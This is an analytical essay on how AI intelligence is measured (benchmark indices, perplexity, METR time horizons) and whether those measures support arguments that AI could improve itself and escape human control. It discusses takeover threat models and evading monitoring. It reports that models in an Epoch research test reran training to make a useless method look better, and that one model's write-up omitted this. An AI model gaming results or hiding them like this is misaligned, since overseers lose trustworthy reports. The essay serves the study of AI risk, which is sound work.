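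OpenAI also published log-perplexity scores for its own models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model, which seems a small difference for such a large change in ability.

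Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the acceleration might be an artefact, partly because newer models train more on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some reassurance, since perplexities on code, web pages and other text correlated strongly across 19 open-weight models, but OpenAI's models could be different.

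If the acceleration is real, it differs from the one in Epoch's index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. Those models are 26 points apart on Epoch's index. Measured by perplexity, there was almost no progress while the index was rising faster and faster.

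### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The main problem with loss is that it ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan supports this with figures from Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's model reports, that version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, because few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.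 The two indices agree to within three points for the models below, which Kaplan uses as examples. The losses and Anthropic's scores are taken from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), by the Japanese news site oaoage.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index, a bigger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's index. On a smaller scale, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 even has a lower loss than o3 but a much lower capability score. Loss therefore doesn't reliably rank finished models, which is the one thing critics concede that benchmark scores can do.

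Kaplan also objects that a company could change its score by adjusting how it trains a model or formats the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. They think auditors would notice anything so blatant but might miss subtler tricks.

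Finally, a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed. They would still welcome the limit as one measure among several.

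Pachocki had himself acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking all three may well be better policy, but it does not provide a single measure.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among the 19 downloadable models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, about 52% of the rate at which the best downloadable models improved overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, models would still improve by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

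### Growth and danger on the two scores

The growth premise is about machines that have far more of something than humans. Epoch's list contains no humans. Testers could add some by giving them the same benchmarks, but the index would then show only whether machines had passed the human level, not whether they had twice or ten times as much capability. The index also can't show why scores are rising. Epoch links the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which people developed, so the acceleration is not evidence that AI was designing better successors. Pachocki expects something closer to Good's story. Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

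The logarithm of perplexity has a unit, the bit, and a true zero, which is perfect prediction. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that nothing before them determines. As with Υ, there is a limit to how far scores can improve, and here nobody knows where it is. Pachocki lists this unknown limit among the difficulties with his proposal. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of the avoidable loss if the limit were 0.6, but only 33% if it were 0.3.

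Text prediction would also be an odd measure for comparing people with machines. Few people could give accurate probabilities for every next token in a large codebase, and even GPT-3.5 would probably do better than people at this task. If so, machines were already superhuman by this measure in 2022, when they were easy to control.

The danger premise is also doubtful for other reasons if intelligence is measured by perplexity. The model that never writes Z could be dangerous despite having the worst possible score, and a raw predictor with an excellent score might do nothing except continue whatever text it receives. Even where perplexity and ability improve together, it is hard to predict from the score which abilities will come next. When OpenAI published its chart, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

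The benchmark index is a better guide than text prediction because it scores finished models on tasks they can do. But under its formula, a more capable model has a better chance on every benchmark, so the index can't represent a model that is brilliant at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored the same on a similar index by Artificial Analysis, although their results on unfamiliar games were very different. A defender of the danger premise would have to name a score above which people lose control, and then explain why a point gained in mathematics brings a machine as close to that loss of control as a point gained in hacking or persuasion.

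## Time horizon, or ability measured in hours of human work

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI ability in human working time. Most people have some idea of what a skilled worker can do in an hour, whereas a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. The system's own working time doesn't count. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

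### From stopwatch to curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They worked in four steps.

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast takes 8 hours.
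2. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.
3. AI agents, each a language model with software that lets it run commands, attempted every task about eight times.
4. For each agent, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

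The curve is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how fast success falls with each doubling of length. It has the same form as Epoch's curve, but the difficulty of a task comes from a stopwatch instead of from the models' results. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 would do as follows:

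| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

To find the agent's 80% horizon, we convert 80% to odds of 4 to 1 and take the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, a factor of about 5. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real agents were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

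METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task.

### Horizons from 2019 to 2026

In the original study, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Across 12 leading models, it doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that it would reach one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029.

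METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The last column below shows what Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes would become after one year at the newer doubling times.

| Models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
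| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 92 hours |

Individual scores also changed considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, mainly because the tasks were different. METR accepts that the new tasks may follow a slightly different trend.

By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a single statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons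 by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Measuring a horizon of t hours requires many tasks of about that length. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the other 26 lengths were estimates. Long tasks are expensive to time, and many need a person to grade them. When METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", it relied mainly on one research task and on information from Anthropic.

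METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

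### What hours offer the risk argument

Working time has a true zero and a familiar unit, so "ten times as long" has a definite meaning. Long projects matter to both the growth premise and the danger premise. Designing a better AI takes people weeks or months of connected work, and escaping human control presumably would too. Kwa and colleagues expect substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. They chose one month as their target partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, and they can't rule out that a system with a one-month horizon could do catastrophic harm. The orthogonality thesis is easy to accept on this measure, since an agent can complete long tasks whatever its final goal, provided it has some reason to try.

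The growth premise needs a human score, though, and people don't have an obvious one. On the most natural reading, a person with x hours to spend has a horizon of x hours. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had timed, who were paid for up to eight hours per task, and got a horizon of about 1.5 hours. By that standard, o3 was already ahead of skilled professionals in 2025. They consider the human figure artificially low because their payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a human number for judging whether an AI has "far more than humans".

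### Length, expertise and familiarity

Longer tasks in the set also tend to need more expertise. Anyone who has used a computer for a while could pick out the shell script, but few people could write the specialised graphics-processor code that makes the trading program faster. A model that learned to write such code would have a longer time horizon even if it got no better at keeping a long project on track.

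Adding long but easy tasks would not fix this. METR explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. The parts of each METR task have to depend on one another, as when each repair to a complex system reveals a new fault. Excluding bundles of small jobs is reasonable, but it doesn't separate stamina from skill in the tasks that remain.

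Some of the progress seems to be in persistence. Kwa and colleagues read through 31 failed attempts by an early GPT-4 model and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its attempts, and o1 did so in 2. But o1 abandoned its task too early in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks it failed were harder.

A task's length also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real repairs to make to METR's software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. In one case, adding simple comments to ten files took the staff less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. AI agents failed all 30 attempts at this task, which is much less surprising if it counts as 90 minutes of work rather than five. METR therefore advises people to read a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new hire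 or a freelancer. An AI trying to outwit a company's security team would face people who know the system well, so the relevant horizon could be several times shorter than the published one.

The trend is more robust than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias in the trend remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a task recorded as eight hours might have taken the people who did the easier tasks 16 hours, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

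### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and for using a computer through its ordinary interface, though some of these data were less reliable. METR reports similar exponential trends across domains but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If the span were three orders of magnitude, a system with a 16-hour horizon in one field could have a horizon of less than a minute in another.

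The similar trends support the growth premise beyond software. But the levels differ, so there is a separate time horizon for each kind of work, which is a problem for a single measure. Someone who uses software horizons to show that AI is becoming more capable, and then assumes an equally long horizon for deceiving people or running a company, is equivocating again.

### Clean tasks and people who fight back

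In the original tasks, a program scores the result, the environment changes only when the agent changes it, no other agents are involved, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes and real-time coordination, and counted how many applied to each of the longer tasks. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

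Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after controlling for task length. But agents were improving just as fast on the messier tasks. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This is METR's best reply to the charge that its tasks are unrealistic, and a reasonable one for ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence about a struggle for control, which would be messier than any task in the set because people would be fighting back.

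An agent with a 50% success rate has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so many copies of an unreliable agent could be very dangerous. However, GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, which shows that attempts are far from independent. In a real conflict, the first failure might also prevent further attempts if it alerted people.

Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the gap between clean tasks and real work is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used Epoch's index to extrapolate 80% horizons from METR's data, then compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. For matching models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The 80% standard is also hard to meet on real work. If a quarter of requests at every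 length are impossible or too vague to satisfy, even a perfect worker would succeed on at most 75% and so have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as an objection, could account for part of the gap, but the finding still counts against treating an hour on METR's tasks as an hour of any other work.

### Ten times as long, and forever

Doubling an AI system's time horizon doubles the length of the tasks it can do, but doesn't represent a fixed gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found direct evidence of this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, where they re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of length makes a task equally harder for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although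 both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did.

They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But in METR's formula, the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the horizon, and that logarithm has risen steadily. Chalmers's rescaling problem therefore applies here too, even though hours have a fixed meaning as a measure of work.

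The scale also behaves oddly at the top. If an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer but levels off at 49%, its 50% horizon is finite. A small improvement that raises that floor to 51% makes the horizon infinite. (METR's fitted curve always falls towards zero, so its estimate would still be finite.) Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at the chosen success rate, would have an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI is ever built, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially and reach infinity when it arrives. That would happen even if people did all the research and no machine ever designed a better one.

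An infinite horizon would only mean that the AI could complete tasks of any length that people can complete. The scale therefore reaches its upper limit at about the level where the growth premise starts, as does the percentage score of Hendrycks and colleagues.

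## Whether one score can support both the growth and the danger premise

An hour of human work is a better unit than most of the alternatives, but nobody knows how well success at METR's tasks predicts success in a struggle for control. The other measures also have gaps, though not always the same ones.

### The measures side by side

In the table, "needs a bridge" means that a premise holds only when a bridge premise is added. "Supported" in the growth column means only that AI systems' scores have risen a long way, not that AI raised them by designing its own successors. When intelligence is measured by test scores, orthogonality holds for systems that have some reason to do well on the test.

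| Measure | Growth | Danger | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Υ) | Needs a bridge from practical tests | False on some reference machines, needs a bridge on others | False for policies, nearly true by definition for designs with a goal slot |
| Goertzel's measure, with the weight on tasks that bear on control | Needs a bridge from other abilities | Nearly true by definition | As for Υ |
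| Optimization power, in bits | Needs a bridge from efficiency to power | False without a bridge about stakes | Nearly true by definition |
| Computational class | False for machines that only write programs | Needs a bridge | Nearly true by definition |
| Alexander's ordinals | False for successors that the designer knows to be truthful | False | Needs a bridge from what an agent reports to what it knows |
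| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Supported by the ARC-AGI tests, needs a bridge to the formula | False for efficiency alone | True for methods of learning, false for some systems with their own goals |
| Ability profile | Supported on written questions | Needs a bridge | Supported |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' percentage | False, because it stops at 100% | Needs a bridge | Supported |
| Dominance at tasks that decide control | Needs a bridge from narrower gains | Nearly true by definition, given access to resources | True if no task on the list depends on the system's goals |
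| Epoch's index | Supported, but with no human score | Needs a bridge | Supported |
| Perplexity | Supported, up to an unknown limit | Probably false | Supported |
| Time horizon | Supported for software | Needs a bridge | Supported |

No measure establishes both the growth premise and the danger premise without further argument. Suppose intelligence means success at achieving goals in the real world, even when people try to prevent it. A system with far more of that than humans would get its way almost by definition, so the danger premise needs little further support. The difficulty is showing that machines will become that successful. If intelligence instead means a test score, anyone can watch the score rise, but it is hard to show that a high scorer could escape human control. By contrast, Υ, computational class and Alexander's ordinals leave both premises in doubt.

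A test that closely resembled a struggle for control could support both premises, so the trade-off is not logically necessary. But testers need tasks they can run cheaply, safely and repeatedly. The ADeLe Team, which promotes the 18 demand scales for language models, points out that an average score is informative only if test conditions match the conditions of use. For the danger premise, the conditions of use would be a struggle for control, which such tasks are bound to match poorly.

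In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad makes a related complaint about the claim that the intelligence of AI systems has grown 33 million times in fifty years. Growth of that size amounts to 25 doublings, one every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law for computer hardware. Thorstad asks for a notion of intelligence on which claims of this size are both true and able to support the argument. If the figure describes hardware, it may well be true, but that growth hasn't made people 33 million times less able to control a computer.

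Thorstad also doubts that rapid growth would last. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Progress also tends to get more expensive. From 1971 to 2014, the chip industry kept up with Moore's law only by using vastly more money and labour, because the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. So a "supported" in the growth column describes past growth and doesn't establish the premise, which is about future growth. A defender can fairly reply that AI researchers, once they exist, would be cheap to copy and could supply the extra labour, but this assumes that high scorers can do research.

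### One capacity that grows and another that matters

Chalmers offers a way to run the argument with two capacities, G and H, instead of a single meaning of intelligence. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. H is a capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science or to take over the world, and it rises if G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

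Suppose people score 100 on G and can build a machine that scores 120. If every machine can in turn build one with 1.2 times its own score, the scores go 100, 120, 144, 173 and so on, and pass 10,000 after 26 generations. H may grow more slowly. If G must rise a thousandfold for H to rise a hundredfold, H takes 38 generations to rise that much.

The link from G to H can be quite loose. Chalmers requires only that for any level of H, some level of G is enough to guarantee it. The link needn't hold for every possible machine, as long as it holds for one type that can keep producing its own kind. The machine with the most G doesn't need much H itself either, if it can create another system that has it. For example, a machine that programs brilliantly but can't persuade anybody might still write a program that can.

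Separating G from H removes the equivocation, because the growth premise is about G and the danger premise is about H. The argument then needs a further premise linking the two, which is an empirical claim and may be false. Chalmers calls the strength of such correlations "a substantive open question" but suspects that enough capacities will correlate. He thinks an explosion is more likely to fail because people or machines choose not to build the next system than because the correlations are too weak.

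### Whether AI abilities rise together

In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. They found that scores on the tests tended to rise together, and found evidence of a general factor like the one psychologists find in human test results.

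Epoch AI has since compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

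Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Almost any test would rank GPT-2 below a model from 2025, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged two to twelve because both increase with age. Epoch notes that benchmarks covering only recent models might disagree more about the ranking. The correlation over time still has some value for the risk argument, because if later models are better at everything, the reason they are better matters less.

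The reason does matter for predicting untested abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude.

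Many models had no score on some benchmarks, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. This may make the common pattern look stronger than it is.

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce much the same data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

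Evidence for the deep world would help a defender of the risk argument, because there a rise in any broad score would bring dangerous abilities with it, whether or not anyone wanted them. In the contingent world, dangerous abilities appear only where somebody has paid for them. This is only partly reassuring, because companies do pay for models that can find security flaws, persuade customers and manage long projects, and a machine trying to escape control could use all of these abilities.

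More recent results also suggest that abilities are partly separate. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Earlier models had become far better at most benchmarks without gaining much of this ability. Small leads on an index may not mean much either. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, but both averaged 65% on realistic tasks from Epoch's own work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

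### Whether high scorers can do research

The growth premise depends on a link between test scores and the ability to improve AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test of that ability. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

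On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded gains it considered out of scope. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

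Newer models that had apparently memorised the paper did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method without saying so. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks.

This was only one task, and a hard one, because researchers publish the methods that worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed too. But the result shows that a model can be among the best on general benchmarks and still be far from replacing the people who improve AI.

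Other evidence suggests that the link exists but is partial. *ImportAI 449* reports that the score on a benchmark in which models train other models rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt. The AI company Prime Intellect found large differences in how models chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results, but no model produced a fundamentally new method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that the progress is in tasks where success is easy to check.

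Benchmarks also tend to test those tasks, so a benchmark score is probably a better guide to this part of research than to the rest. The growth premise may not depend on the rest at first, because machines could improve their successors for some time just by applying known methods more carefully. Nobody knows how much they would improve this way.

### Whether high scorers have dangerous abilities

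The danger premise depends on a different link, between the score and the ability to do harm. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Anyone who relied on the broad index by Artificial Analysis would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do as well as GPT-6 Astra, because the two tie on it.

A test with only two outcomes can exaggerate differences, as when one student just passes an exam and another just fails, so the two models may have been closer in hacking ability than the results suggest. But a loss of control might likewise depend on whether a model can get past some barrier, and an index that doesn't reflect such a difference would be a poor warning of it.

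Epoch's index does somewhat better here, since GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on it in October. But Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field, so a low score would be no reassurance about a model trained mainly for hacking. Testing hacking directly avoids this problem, but then a defender of the argument must also state the growth premise in terms of hacking and explain why hacking would be enough to take control.

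The network result also suggests that the dangerous capacity could arrive before the self-amplifying one. In Chalmers's argument, the self-amplifying capacity grows first and brings the dangerous one with it. GPT-6 Astra could break into a hardened network, though one without active defenders, before it could match a training method it had apparently memorised. AI could therefore develop seriously dangerous abilities while people still do much of the work of improving it.

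### Whether greater intelligence brings control

Even if the links are strong, and machines with high scores are better than people at science, planning and persuasion, they might still not gain control. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that humans became powerful through shared, accumulated knowledge and institutions that let them work together, rather than through individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean.

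Grace therefore thinks it is a mistake to compare one machine with one person and then expect the machine to outdo a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, an advantage that falls far short of world domination. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and people may refuse to give these to machines they don't trust.

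The obvious answer is that humans are too alike for the differences between them to tell us much about a machine with far more intelligence. Grace replies that the human range is often wide. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while rough guesses put an amateur between 400 and 2,800 points above random play. Human skill in chess therefore varies a lot, but a machine could still be far outside the human range, as chess programs now are.

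Grace also points out that people will have AI tools of their own, which affects the comparison with humans in both premises. The danger premise should compare an independent AI with people who use such tools, but most test scores compare AI with people working unaided. An AI could be far ahead of an unaided person but only slightly ahead of someone with good AI tools. A reader of the essay replied that two AIs would still beat a human with an AI, because AIs think and communicate faster. That seems right for quick exchanges, but Grace thinks the gap could be small for large projects, where a short delay hardly matters.

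Grace also finds that the standard argument proves too much, because it would apply to corporations. They pursue goals, outperform any individual and seek power, yet people generally keep them under control. Grace accepts that the difference may be that corporations consist of humans, who can refuse to cooperate, but then the argument has to include this point. The difference also supports the argument, because an AI that could do without human staff would be free of that restraint.

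The best reply to the main objection starts from Grace's concessions. AI systems can be numerous and can read most of what people have written, and Grace guesses that they will be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating. Grace thinks they probably could take over if together they were as capable as a million human civilisations. Stewart (2026), in another *Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models, or about one for every four people.

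Most of those agents would be less capable than the leading models and would do different jobs for different owners, so their number alone does not settle the matter. As Grace points out, the danger depends on how much of their work serves their own goals, and how much of that work goes into gaining power. But the reply does show how machines could overcome the limits of individual intelligence by forming something like a society. A benchmark score, like Υ, would not reflect this, because it is the same whether a model's owner runs one copy or a million.
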